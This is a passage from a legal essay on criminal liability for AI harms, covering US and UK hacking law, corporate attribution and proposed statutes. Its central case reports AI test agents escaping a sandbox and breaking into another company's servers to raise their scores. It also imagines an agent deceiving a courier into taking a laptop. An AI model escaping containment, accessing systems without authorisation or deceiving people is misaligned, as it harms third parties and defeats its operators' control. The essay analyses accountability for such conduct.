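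Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, divides cases into three groups. The Act plainly covers someone who tells an agent to hack, and probably doesn't cover someone whose agent does something nobody could have anticipated. The middle group is users who give a capable agent a broad goal. The firm thinks courts may ask whether unauthorised access was foreseeable enough in these cases to satisfy the Act. OpenAI's test probably belongs in this middle group. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and a court that accepted it in place of intention would be punishing the careless access that Congress meant to exclude.

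Alston & Bird also think wilful blindness may matter in the middle group. The doctrine would help a prosecutor most if the break-in was already under way. Suppose an engineer had told a manager during the attack that the agents were almost certainly inside another company's network, and the manager had told everyone to stop reading the logs until the test was over. The manager would then have believed the access was already happening and avoided confirming it. If the manager had simply let the agents carry on after being told, a prosecutor would hardly need the doctrine, because leaving them running would have been a choice to continue the access. Nothing in the public accounts shows that anyone did either. The argument that companies must know about the danger after repeated incidents would help a prosecutor much less, because it concerns what agents might do in a future test.

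Paul Ohm suggests replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the attack, which at least shows how much depends on a guilty human mind. According to LASST, METR found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that in a notebook during the attack, the notebook would be close to a confession. The company could be guilty too, because American law generally holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

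Voss reports an answer to this from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who notes that models are neither people nor employees. Existing law therefore provides no way to find a company guilty based on its agent's apparent purpose. Voss finds this result absurd and gives the example of a bot that robs a bank after being told to make as much money as possible. Most people would agree that somebody should answer for the robbery. But the bot's owner may have been reckless or negligent, and a legislature can punish that without making a court pretend that he intended to rob a bank.

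### A person does the accessing

Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the models certainly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, and that this intent is what matters under the statute. On this argument, it would not matter that no human shared the intent.

A ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, makes this harder to maintain. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser with an agent that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity kept letting customers send it there. A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit rejected the injunction in early August. Techdirt reports that the court treated a person, not the agentic tool, as the one "accessing" the site under the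 CFAA.

If the access is a person's, the natural reading is that the intention must be too. On that reading, a prosecutor could not combine a company's access with a model's purpose. The ruling isn't conclusive, because it came in a civil dispute over a preliminary injunction, and Perplexity's agent went where its users sent it, so the court didn't need to consider an agent that went somewhere on its own.

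According to Techdirt, the difficult part is deciding who does the accessing. With Perplexity, it could be the customer who asks for toilet paper or the company that runs the agent. The Hugging Face attack is simpler in this respect because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so everyone who might have accessed Hugging Face's computers worked for the same company. The difficulty there is intent, since none of these people seems to have meant to access the computers.

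### The Computer Misuse Act

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, leads to much the same result. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers how the Act would apply to a similar attack prosecuted in Britain. The basic offence, in section 1, requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI's staff apparently lacked. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where someone recklessly or negligently releases a system that can cause real harm.

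Section 1 also requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised, but the intention need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data. A person who sends out an agent to break into whatever it can find is therefore guilty even if they have no idea whose computer it will enter, just as not knowing the victim was no defence in the Berlin street race case. OpenAI's staff would not be convicted, because they didn't intend unauthorised access to anyone's computer.

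Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it covers people who are reckless about whether they will impair a computer. But the defendant must do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and know at the time that it is unauthorised. Parliament, like Congress, relaxed the mental state required for the damage but kept a demanding one for the intrusion. Starting an agent in one's own laboratory is an authorised act. Even if the agent's later acts count as the company's, somebody at the company must know that those acts are unauthorised.

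### The California lawsuits

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, in a case covered by ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In the civil suit, LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking a criminal statute, section 502 of California's Penal Code. It can do so because California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws.

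California's section 502 is broader than the CFAA in two ways. It covers someone who "causes" a computer "to be accessed", which describes starting an agent much better than "accesses" does. It also requires the defendant to act only "knowingly", while the CFAA requires intent. The dispute over aggregate certainty could therefore decide a case under section 502, though it hardly arises under the CFAA. A company that expects ten break-ins a year would knowingly cause computers to be accessed without permission if the court accepted that a company knows what is practically certain to happen over a year of tests, but not if the court looked at each test separately.

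LASST may not need the aggregate view. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's more direct allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The strength of that allegation depends largely on what the staff knew when they restarted the tests on 7 July. Knowing that agents had reached the internet would not quite amount to knowing that they were going to enter someone else's computer. LASST would have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor using the same section would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

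LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section doesn't apply to criminal cases. It may also have limited effect in this case, because a plaintiff who relies on section 502 has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can dispute that without offering autonomy as a defence.

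LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI may well object that LASST chose to do this, and that the attack harmed Hugging Face rather than LASST. The non-profit wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

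California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither allegation requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Bonta can therefore rely on the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which would not be enough under the CFAA. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

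The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be at most $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more to the company.

### No criminal charges yet

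*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that no criminal charges had followed the intrusions. Boone's account of the Californian suit a month later mentions civil actions by at least eight other states over ChatGPT but no prosecution. No prosecutor appears to have announced charges by early December.

On 2 June, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues warn companies that the order increases their exposure. But an executive order can't create a crime or remove an element from one. The word "illegally" refers back to the CFAA, under which prosecutors must still prove intentional access. The order gives them a reason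 to pursue criminals who use agents as tools, but it doesn't mention companies whose agents escape.

In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The bureau had not announced any investigation of the AI companies at the time. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more broadly to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to hack anyone.

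Prosecutors may also decline to bring a case they could win. Zweiback thinks the department might want to make an example of a company whose agent caused substantial damage. Techdirt cites a suggestion by the news site TechCrunch that charges would be more likely if the agents had hit critical infrastructure or belonged to a Chinese company. Greater damage would make a prosecution more attractive and could satisfy the damage element more clearly than copied data does, but it would not help prove that anyone had intended the access. Two senators have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents.

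## The accountability gap: companies, divided work and missing mental states

Whenever an AI model causes harm, somebody built it, launched it or gave it a task. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating this causal responsibility from legal liability. An accountability gap exists when people have contributed to a serious harm but no person or company meets the requirements of any fitting offence.

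A criminal penalty closes the accountability gap only if the offence covers the harm itself. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), the car's software had mistaken the accident for a side-on collision. Prosecutors did not charge Cruise over her injuries. The company did admit sending a federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging, and it paid a criminal fine of $500,000. That offence was comparatively easy to prove because people had written the report.

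The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, recounts, Matthias thought that manufacturers could not fairly answer for learning machines whose behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Society would have to ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. An operator with a measured failure rate can predict much more than Matthias's manufacturers could. If it still escapes criminal liability, there are three likely reasons:

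- The offence requires more than awareness of a risk. Even if OpenAI's staff were reckless about their agents escaping, American hacking law requires intentional access.
- No single person has the required mental state. One employee knows about the danger and another makes the decision.
- The link between decision and harm is too indirect. A manager was careless, but nobody can prove that the carelessness caused this injury.

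The lawsuit over Wanda Holbrook's death shows how hard it can be to prove an indirect causal link. In 2015, an assembly robot at a car plant bypassed its safety protocols, entered an unauthorised area and crushed her head (Diamantis 2021, *Algorithms Acting Badly*). Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not argue that any of them had killed her directly, so he had to identify an earlier careless act that led to her death. The case was still going on more than five years after the accident, and a prosecutor would have faced a higher standard of proof. Sachoulidou expects AI to make such cases harder. Many departments and companies shape a system before it reaches the market, and it may then behave in ways its designers did not foresee, which could break the causal link altogether.

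When senior people escape liability, someone more junior may take the blame. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the backup driver. Mukherjee and Chang also cite a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a crash that happened while Autopilot was on. They argue that liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had.

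### Where a known rate falls short

The table gives the lowest mental state that is usually enough for criminal liability for each kind of harm. It leaves out special offences for drivers, employers and regulated industries. The last column covers an operator that knows its model's failure rate but not which uses will go wrong.

| Harm | United States | England | Is knowing the rate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
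| Death | Criminal negligence | Gross negligence | It can be, if taking the risk was bad enough |
| Injury | Recklessness | Recklessness | It can be, if the risk was unjustified |
| Hacking | Intentional access | Knowledge that the access or other act is unauthorised | **Falls short in both** |
| Fraud | Intent to defraud | Dishonesty, and awareness that a statement might be false | **Falls short in the US**, and usually in England |
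| Obscene material | Knowledge of the content | None, but there is a defence for people with no reason to suspect | **Falls short in the US**, unclear in England |

English fraud law demands more of operators than American law does. Suppose an insurer's sales chatbot wrongly tells one customer in 500 that a policy covers flooding. An American prosecutor would have to prove that somebody intended to defraud customers. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, it is enough that the defendant knew the statement "is, or might be, untrue or misleading", and a manager who has read the failure rate arguably knows this about everything the chatbot tells customers. The insurer also intends to profit from the conversations, so if a court treated the chatbot's statements as the insurer's own, the case would depend on whether the insurer was dishonest. Few jurors would call an insurer dishonest for errors it was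 trying to reduce, but more might if its managers had noticed that the errors raised sales and left them alone.

The two countries also differ on obscene material. Since *Smith v. California* (1959), American prosecutors have had to prove that a seller knew something about the material's contents. A companion app's owners may know that one reply in 10,000 is obscene, but they have not seen the one in the indictment. England's Obscene Publications Act 1959 gives a defence to anyone who proves that they had not examined the material and had no reasonable cause to suspect it. The app's owners have good reason to suspect that some of its replies are obscene. Asking whether they have reason to suspect a particular reply raises the same problem as asking whether the medical chatbot's managers know that Mrs Adams will get a wrong answer.

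For deaths and injuries, a prosecutor can feasibly prove the required mental state. More often, the difficulty is that the relevant knowledge is divided among different people in a company.

### One team measures and another launches

Suppose the medical chatbot belongs to a lab that also runs the service. Its evaluation team finds one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations. The team has been told to expect a pilot of 1,000 conversations a year, so it estimates the chance of any harm that year at about 1% and sees no need for a $400,000 dose filter. The product team then signs a contract for 10 million conversations a year. It has never seen the error rate, only a message that the model passed its safety tests.

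Neither team has behaved outrageously, but anyone with both numbers could have multiplied them and expected 100 harmful answers a year, 80 of which the filter would have prevented. Whether the lab is guilty depends on how the law attributes a mental state to a company.

American law uses a rule called *respondeat superior*, or "let the master answer". As Diamantis explains, it treats whatever employees do and think in the course of their work as the company's own acts and thoughts. It applies even if an employee was disobeying orders or if helping the company was only a secondary aim. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of criminal liability for companies in 1909. A junior employee can make a large company guilty, but somebody must still have committed the offence. At the lab, the evaluators knew the rate, but the product manager, who launched the service, did not. If an evaluator had emailed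 the report to the product manager, who then launched without the filter, both the manager and the lab might have been reckless.

The English rule is narrower. The wrongdoer must have been a senior manager using powers that came with the job (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). The heads of both teams might well be senior managers, but each still lacks half of the knowledge needed for guilt. If a junior product manager had read the report and launched anyway, an American court could convict the company for the junior's recklessness, but an English court could do so only if a senior manager had also been reckless. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, argues that English law has no stable framework for faults spread across an organisation.

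### Pooling what employees know

Some American courts have combined employees' knowledge and attributed it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". A federal appeals court approved that instruction and upheld the bank's conviction.

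This doctrine would attribute both numbers to the lab, but it would less clearly make the lab reckless, because nobody there was conscious of the risk. A prosecutor would also have to attribute to the lab a conclusion that no employee had drawn. A court might overlook this step because multiplying the two numbers is so easy, but many risks become apparent only after weeks of analysis. If undrawn conclusions counted, a company with thousands of employees would have enough scattered information to "know" about almost any accident it later had.

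The argument for pooling is that companies could otherwise escape liability by keeping their teams apart. A reasonable compromise would be to pool knowledge only if the company had no good reason for the separation. The bank case fits this quite well, since the appeals court also pointed to evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties. If the lab's executives had told evaluators not to send error rates to product managers, pooling would seem fair, and the executives themselves might be wilfully blind. Pooling would seem much harsher if a conscientious evaluator had sent the report to an address that no longer worked.

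The lab might never face the argument in practice. Diamantis notes that the doctrine has had only limited uptake outside the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided the bank case.

### Systems intentionality

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2025) sets out a model called systems intentionality, in which a company's state of mind is found in its systems of conduct, policies and practices rather than in the minds of its employees. These include automated tools, default settings and steps that the company has left out. Under this model, a company is presumed to know the critical features of any system it runs successfully, because otherwise the system could work only by luck. A company that claims something was a mistake has to prove it.

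Two judges of Australia's High Court used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college had removed two controls that protected students from exploitation, even though it knew about that risk. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the court unanimously found the college's conduct unconscionable and held its chief executive liable as an accessory. The two judges found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. This was a civil case, but Australia's federal Criminal Code has a related provision that allows a court to find that a company authorised an offence because its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach. Prosecutors have rarely relied on it.

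Bant's model suits the divided lab better than the American and English rules do. The relevant system is the lab's whole release process, which allows a medical service to launch without anyone checking the error rate against the number of patients. Bant would treat the missing check as evidence of the lab's priorities. Justice Edelman, one of the two judges, described the idea more narrowly, as covering systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant worries that this would let companies deny responsibility for bad practices that developed without formal approval, as the lab's may have.

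The model is harder to apply to the errors themselves. Bant imagines a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. If this keeps happening and the cook changes nothing, the conclusion that the cook means to make pancakes becomes irresistible. The chatbot, however, gives 99,999 acceptable answers for every harmful one. Harmful answers still recur about 100 times a year, and on a crude reading of the model, the company would intend every one even if it had spent a fortune trying to eliminate them. A fairer version would count only errors that the company could reasonably have corrected, but that is close to asking whether the risk was justified, which is already part of recklessness.

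Requiring companies to prove that they made a mistake is also much harder to accept in a criminal trial than in a civil one. The prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's mental state beyond reasonable doubt, and an unexplained error does not meet that standard.

### Treating the model as an employee

Under all these rules, courts look for a guilty mind among a company's people or in its procedures. Diamantis would let them consider what the AI model did as well. Companies answer for their employees because they control the employees' work and benefit from it, and Diamantis argues that both reasons apply equally to algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for criminal harm the algorithm caused, just as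 if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis says some companies are now rapidly automating their work to limit their liability.

This supplies an act, but most offences also require a mental state. An earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind*, draws on the philosophical idea that a person's mind can include tools such as a calculator or an address file. A company's mind could similarly include its algorithms, and courts could infer culpable mental states from patterns of harmful conduct. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* pursues a similar goal with formal measures of what a company knows, which courts could audit.

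Under the proposal, OpenAI could be guilty of hacking Hugging Face even though no human at OpenAI had intended the access. If 700 OpenAI employees had spent two and a half days breaking into another company's servers to improve their test scores, nobody would doubt that they meant to get in. OpenAI might dispute that it had substantial control over agents that had escaped, but it had built them, was running them for its own purposes and could switch them off.

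The proposal would do much less about scattered errors. A nurse who makes an honest mistake in one call out of 100,000 has not committed a crime, so there would be no offence to attribute to the health service. The same would presumably apply to a chatbot with that error rate. This seems right, but it means the proposal mainly helps with conduct that looks purposeful.

Slabe's main objection is that under *respondeat superior* a company's precautions have no bearing on its guilt, because the agent's conduct counts as the company's own. This is a serious problem for anyone who runs agents at scale. A company that runs a million tests a year, with one break-in per 100,000, would commit about ten crimes a year. If it made its tests a hundred times safer, it would still commit one about every ten years. Diamantis can reply that companies already bear this risk with human employees and that the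 breadth of the rule gives them a strong reason to train and supervise staff. But the fear of going to prison themselves also helps keep employees honest, and a model has no such fear.

Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern, since investigating what hundreds of agents did is complex and expensive. Diamantis accepts that deciding who controls and benefits from an algorithm would take a lot of evidence and produce somewhat unpredictable results, and that several companies may share control of one algorithm. A later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), sets out criteria for any rule that would hold companies liable for their algorithms, and finds that most available liability models fail them.

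### Reading intent from a model's design

Mukherjee and Chang take a more cautious approach. Their framework, Operational Agency, does not treat the AI as a person or an employee. It uses the AI's design and records as evidence about the people responsible for it:

- What the system was built to pursue, such as the reward it received in training, is evidence of what its makers intended.
- What the system could predict, including any risk scores and warnings it logged, is evidence of what they could foresee.
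- The safeguards they gave it, or left out, are evidence of how careful they were.

An accompanying diagram maps how each person, company and AI system influenced the others, so that a court can divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

For criminal cases, Mukherjee and Chang rely partly on the doctrine of innocent agency. Under this doctrine, someone who tricks a child into carrying stolen goods out of a shop is guilty of theft, even though the child is not. They call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent. The comparison works well for the pornographic chatbot in Yuyao, whose developers had written instructions to produce what they wanted. But the doctrine requires a person who wilfully causes the crime, so it doesn't fit the case of OpenAI's agents. The agents were trying to raise their test scores, which does not show that any human wanted them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

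A more general weakness is that the framework can confuse what a machine recorded with what a person knew. Mukherjee and Chang would charge developers with "constructive knowledge" of any risk their system had flagged. Suppose the medical chatbot logged a low confidence score alongside a fatal answer, and nobody read the log. Constructive knowledge means that someone should have known, which in criminal law is negligence. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that ignored machine warnings could support a finding of wilful blindness. Under the *Global-Tech* test, a manager who switched off the warnings after reading a few alarming ones might be wilfully blind, but one who had never opened the log would not.

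Operational Agency is therefore more useful for proving recklessness or negligence than for replacing intention. Its five case studies concern a car collision, housing, hiring, policing and rent-setting, and none is a criminal prosecution. Mukherjee and Chang also leave part of the gap open on purpose. They would find nobody at fault if an AI with sound safeguards did something that no reasonable developer could have foreseen.

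### Crimes with no human culprit

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider the same possibility in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They ask what the law should do if an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, and the crime cannot be reduced to any human's fault. This could happen because the police cannot identify the culprit, because so many people contributed that working out their shares is impractical, or because everyone involved did something too minor or too innocent to count as a crime.

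Two of Krook's scenarios show how this could happen. In one, an anonymous user gives an AI agent its instructions and nobody can find out what the user intended. In another, the user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime to do it. The agent might also hire people online to do the physical work. Suppose a user asks for a report on a competitor's prices, and the agent pays a courier to collect a laptop from the competitor's office, telling the courier that it needs repair. The courier believes the story, the user wanted only a report, and the agent is not a legal person. Nobody would be guilty of stealing the laptop unless the user had been reckless in a way that an offence covers.

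Abbott and Sarch discuss punishing the AI itself but, as Diamantis notes, ultimately reject the idea.

Some apparent examples of this gap have human culprits. For an exhibition in Switzerland in 2014, a group of artists wrote a program that spent $100 a week in bitcoin on random items from an online black market. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the exhibits and later returned everything except the pills, and prosecutors charged nobody. Although the artists had not selected the pills, they had chosen to let a program shop at random in a market full of drugs, and Swiss law counts *dolus eventualis* as intention. Prosecutors could have made a respectable case against them without a new theory of AI crime.

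### Whether the gap is a problem

A sceptic can argue that the gap is small. Anyone who has read a failure rate is aware of a risk, so the main question is whether taking that risk was justified, and existing recklessness offences already include that test. If someone dies, gross negligence may be enough for a conviction. Prosecutions might be rare only because few cases have involved a serious injury, a clear cause and an obviously unreasonable decision.

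The national health service's figures support much of this argument. Existing law can cover the 80 injuries a year that the dose filter would have prevented. The 20 that would happen even with the filter count towards the accountability gap as defined, because they are serious harms for which nobody has committed an offence. But if the managers have taken every sensible precaution, nobody deserves punishment for them. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how badly the law is working, and a better measure would count only harms that someone could reasonably have prevented.

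Sachoulidou defends leaving some harms without a culprit. If the AI's unpredictability breaks the causal link, convicting the human who was supposed to be in charge would treat that person as a mere means of reducing impunity. Criminal law is also meant to be fragmentary, covering only some wrongs and leaving the rest to other kinds of law. Sachoulidou writes that acknowledging the gap would be the best solution in such cases, but the article still ends by favouring more regulation.

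The sceptics' case is weaker for hacking. OpenAI's agents did things that would clearly have been crimes if a person had done them, yet even proving that the staff were reckless would probably not be enough to convict anyone. Civil law can address such cases only if victims are willing to sue, and Hugging Face instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe calls this rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Slabe adds that damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong.

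Divided work is the other case that sceptics cannot easily dismiss. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* warns that AI may cause harm without any human or company having the required state of mind, and suggests that the law may eventually hold companies accountable in ways that make managers' personal fault matter little. English law has already moved in this direction for deaths. If a patient of the divided lab died, prosecutors could use the Corporate Manslaughter Act, which does not require any one manager to be guilty. In the United States, prosecutors could try to show that the product manager was criminally negligent for launching a medical service without asking about its error rate.

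But if the patient survived with permanent injuries, prosecutors in both countries would generally need to prove recklessness, unless a health and safety offence applied. Nobody at the lab was aware of the danger. An email from one team to the other would probably have led the lab to buy the filter. If the lab had launched without the filter anyway, the email would have exposed the product manager to prosecution, so a lawyer concerned only with criminal liability might prefer that nobody sent it.

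## Proposed offences of recklessness and negligence

Legislators can close part of the accountability gap by creating offences that require less than intention. Much of the debate about these offences is over whether companies must have been reckless or merely negligent, but what they must have been reckless or negligent about matters at least as much. An offence of knowingly injuring a patient raises again the dispute about whether the national health service's managers know that harm will come, which legislators can mostly avoid by making it an offence for managers to run a chatbot they know to be dangerous. Managers can learn from a test report how dangerous a chatbot is before anyone has used it.

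Legislators and law reformers in the United States, Canada, Italy and Singapore have proposed or discussed offences of this general kind. None appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

### Knowing that something is dangerous

California has had an offence like this for animals since 1872. Under section 399 of its Penal Code, the owner of a "mischievous" animal commits a felony if he knows its propensities, fails to keep it with ordinary care, and it kills someone who took reasonable precautions. The jury convicted Marjorie Knoller's husband, Robert Noel, under this section even though he was out when their two dogs killed a neighbour. Prosecutors had to show that he knew what the dogs were like, but not that he expected an attack that day.

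A failure rate is also a kind of propensity. If a statute requires knowledge of the propensity, a manager who has read and believed the test report has that knowledge, and the court need not decide whether to look at one conversation or a year of them. Such a statute also makes wilful blindness more useful to prosecutors, because that doctrine covers existing facts such as a failure rate.

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (GUARD Act) shows how much it can matter which fact a defendant must know or recklessly disregard. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025 to protect children from harmful chatbots. The original text made it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of inducing minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The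 Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text. The version it reported on 11 May 2026 requires the company to know or recklessly disregard that the chatbot actually engages minors in such conduct, or describes or simulates it to them erotically.

Suppose a general-purpose homework chatbot has 10 million conversations with children a year, and testers find that one in 100,000 turns sexual in a way the bill prohibits. Under the original text, the company is guilty at launch, before any child has used the chatbot, because it knows that the chatbot poses a risk. It would still be guilty if it had spent heavily to cut the rate to one in 10 million, because the text doesn't require the risk to be substantial or unjustified. A court might read those requirements into "reckless disregard", but a company that has measured the rate acts knowingly, and the knowledge standard doesn't include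 them. Taken literally, the original text would have banned almost every general-purpose chatbot whose developer had tested it honestly.

The committee's version is narrower, but it is unclear how often a chatbot must do something to count as doing it. People say that a dog bites if it has bitten twice in its life, but not that a kettle leaks if it has leaked once in 100,000 uses. If the chatbot is judged like the dog, the company probably becomes guilty once it learns of a few sexual conversations with children and leaves the chatbot running. If it is judged like the kettle, a rate of one in 100,000 may never be enough. American courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which would help the company.

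A better draft would keep the reference to risk but narrow it. For example, it could cover a company that knows its chatbot poses a substantial risk to children and unreasonably fails to reduce that risk. The homework company would then be guilty if it had left out the filters a careful competitor would use to save a little money, but not if it had used them.

The GUARD Act also has an offence about suicide, self-harm and violence. The original text applied that offence's mental state to what the chatbot does, not to a risk, so the bill used both methods. The reported text covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit such acts. Neither offence requires a child to be injured, and neither would reach the medical chatbot, because they don't cover wrong doses. The bill also excludes chatbots that give only contextualised replies and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose.

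The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 "per offense". The prohibited act is making the chatbot publicly available, so a company that launches one chatbot has arguably committed one offence, however many children the chatbot harms. A large developer could easily afford that fine. The bill doesn't provide for prison, and federal law classes an offence without a possible prison sentence as an infraction, the lowest grade.

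The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar. It will lapse if it does not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a second bill on 1 October 2026, after the AI agent intrusions. It would amend the CFAA so that prosecutors could charge the developers and operators of agents that hack other people's computers.

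*US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill to Prevent Malicious Automated Attacks* (Yeh, 2026) describes a bill under which a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against it. This standard is close to California's law on dangerous animals, with the agent's capability taking the place of the animal's propensity. The developer would not have to intend any access, or even foresee a particular break-in.

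OpenAI's July test shows how large the change would be. Under the present CFAA, a prosecutor has to find a person who intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, and there probably wasn't one. Under the new bill, knowledge would hardly be in dispute, because OpenAI was running the test to measure how well its models could hack. The trial would be about whether the sandbox and the monitoring were reasonable, and whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests on 7 July. (The bill could apply only to future incidents, since the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.)

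Elimu Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents, which Johnson reports, would also become much stronger. Earlier break-ins do little to show that a company knew another would happen, but they are good evidence that it should have known its agents were capable of one.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether a developer must have been aware of the danger to be liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), published before the announcement, reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness requires awareness of the danger, but the "should have known" wording Yeh describes also covers developers who never noticed it. Staff who missed the signs of an escape, as OpenAI's may have, could therefore be guilty under that wording but not of reckless design.

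The rule for operators is less clear. In Yeh's summary, operators are liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. This mixes knowledge with recklessness, and it attributes the recklessness to the agent when it should be the operator's state of mind. If operators have to be reckless, a business could be guilty if it read repeated warnings that its purchasing agent steals passwords and still left the agent connected to its suppliers' systems. If operators have to know that the agent will do damage, the business could reply that the agent usually does none, which would reopen the dispute about rates. Roll Call's phrase "reckless deployment" suggests that the senators mean to require recklessness.

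According to Yeh, federal and state attorneys general could also prosecute developers and operators who attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. But an attempt normally requires intent, so a company that was merely careless would probably be liable only after an intrusion. Yeh reports that Murphy said executives might go to prison if their companies' products cause damage.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the CFAA might not help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. This seems like a problem that drafting could solve. Congress could write the offence to cover any software that its makers know can break into computers without further instructions, which would include Robert Morris's worm as well as an AI agent.

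It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had done so, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only that they had announced plans to introduce it. Like the GUARD Act, it would lapse in January. The White House is also unsympathetic to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules.

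### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for corporations when their chatbots, in Espy's (2026) words, "engage in crimes" (*Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Uthmeier has accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) adds that a court could suspend a convicted company's business, and describes the proposal as covering companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

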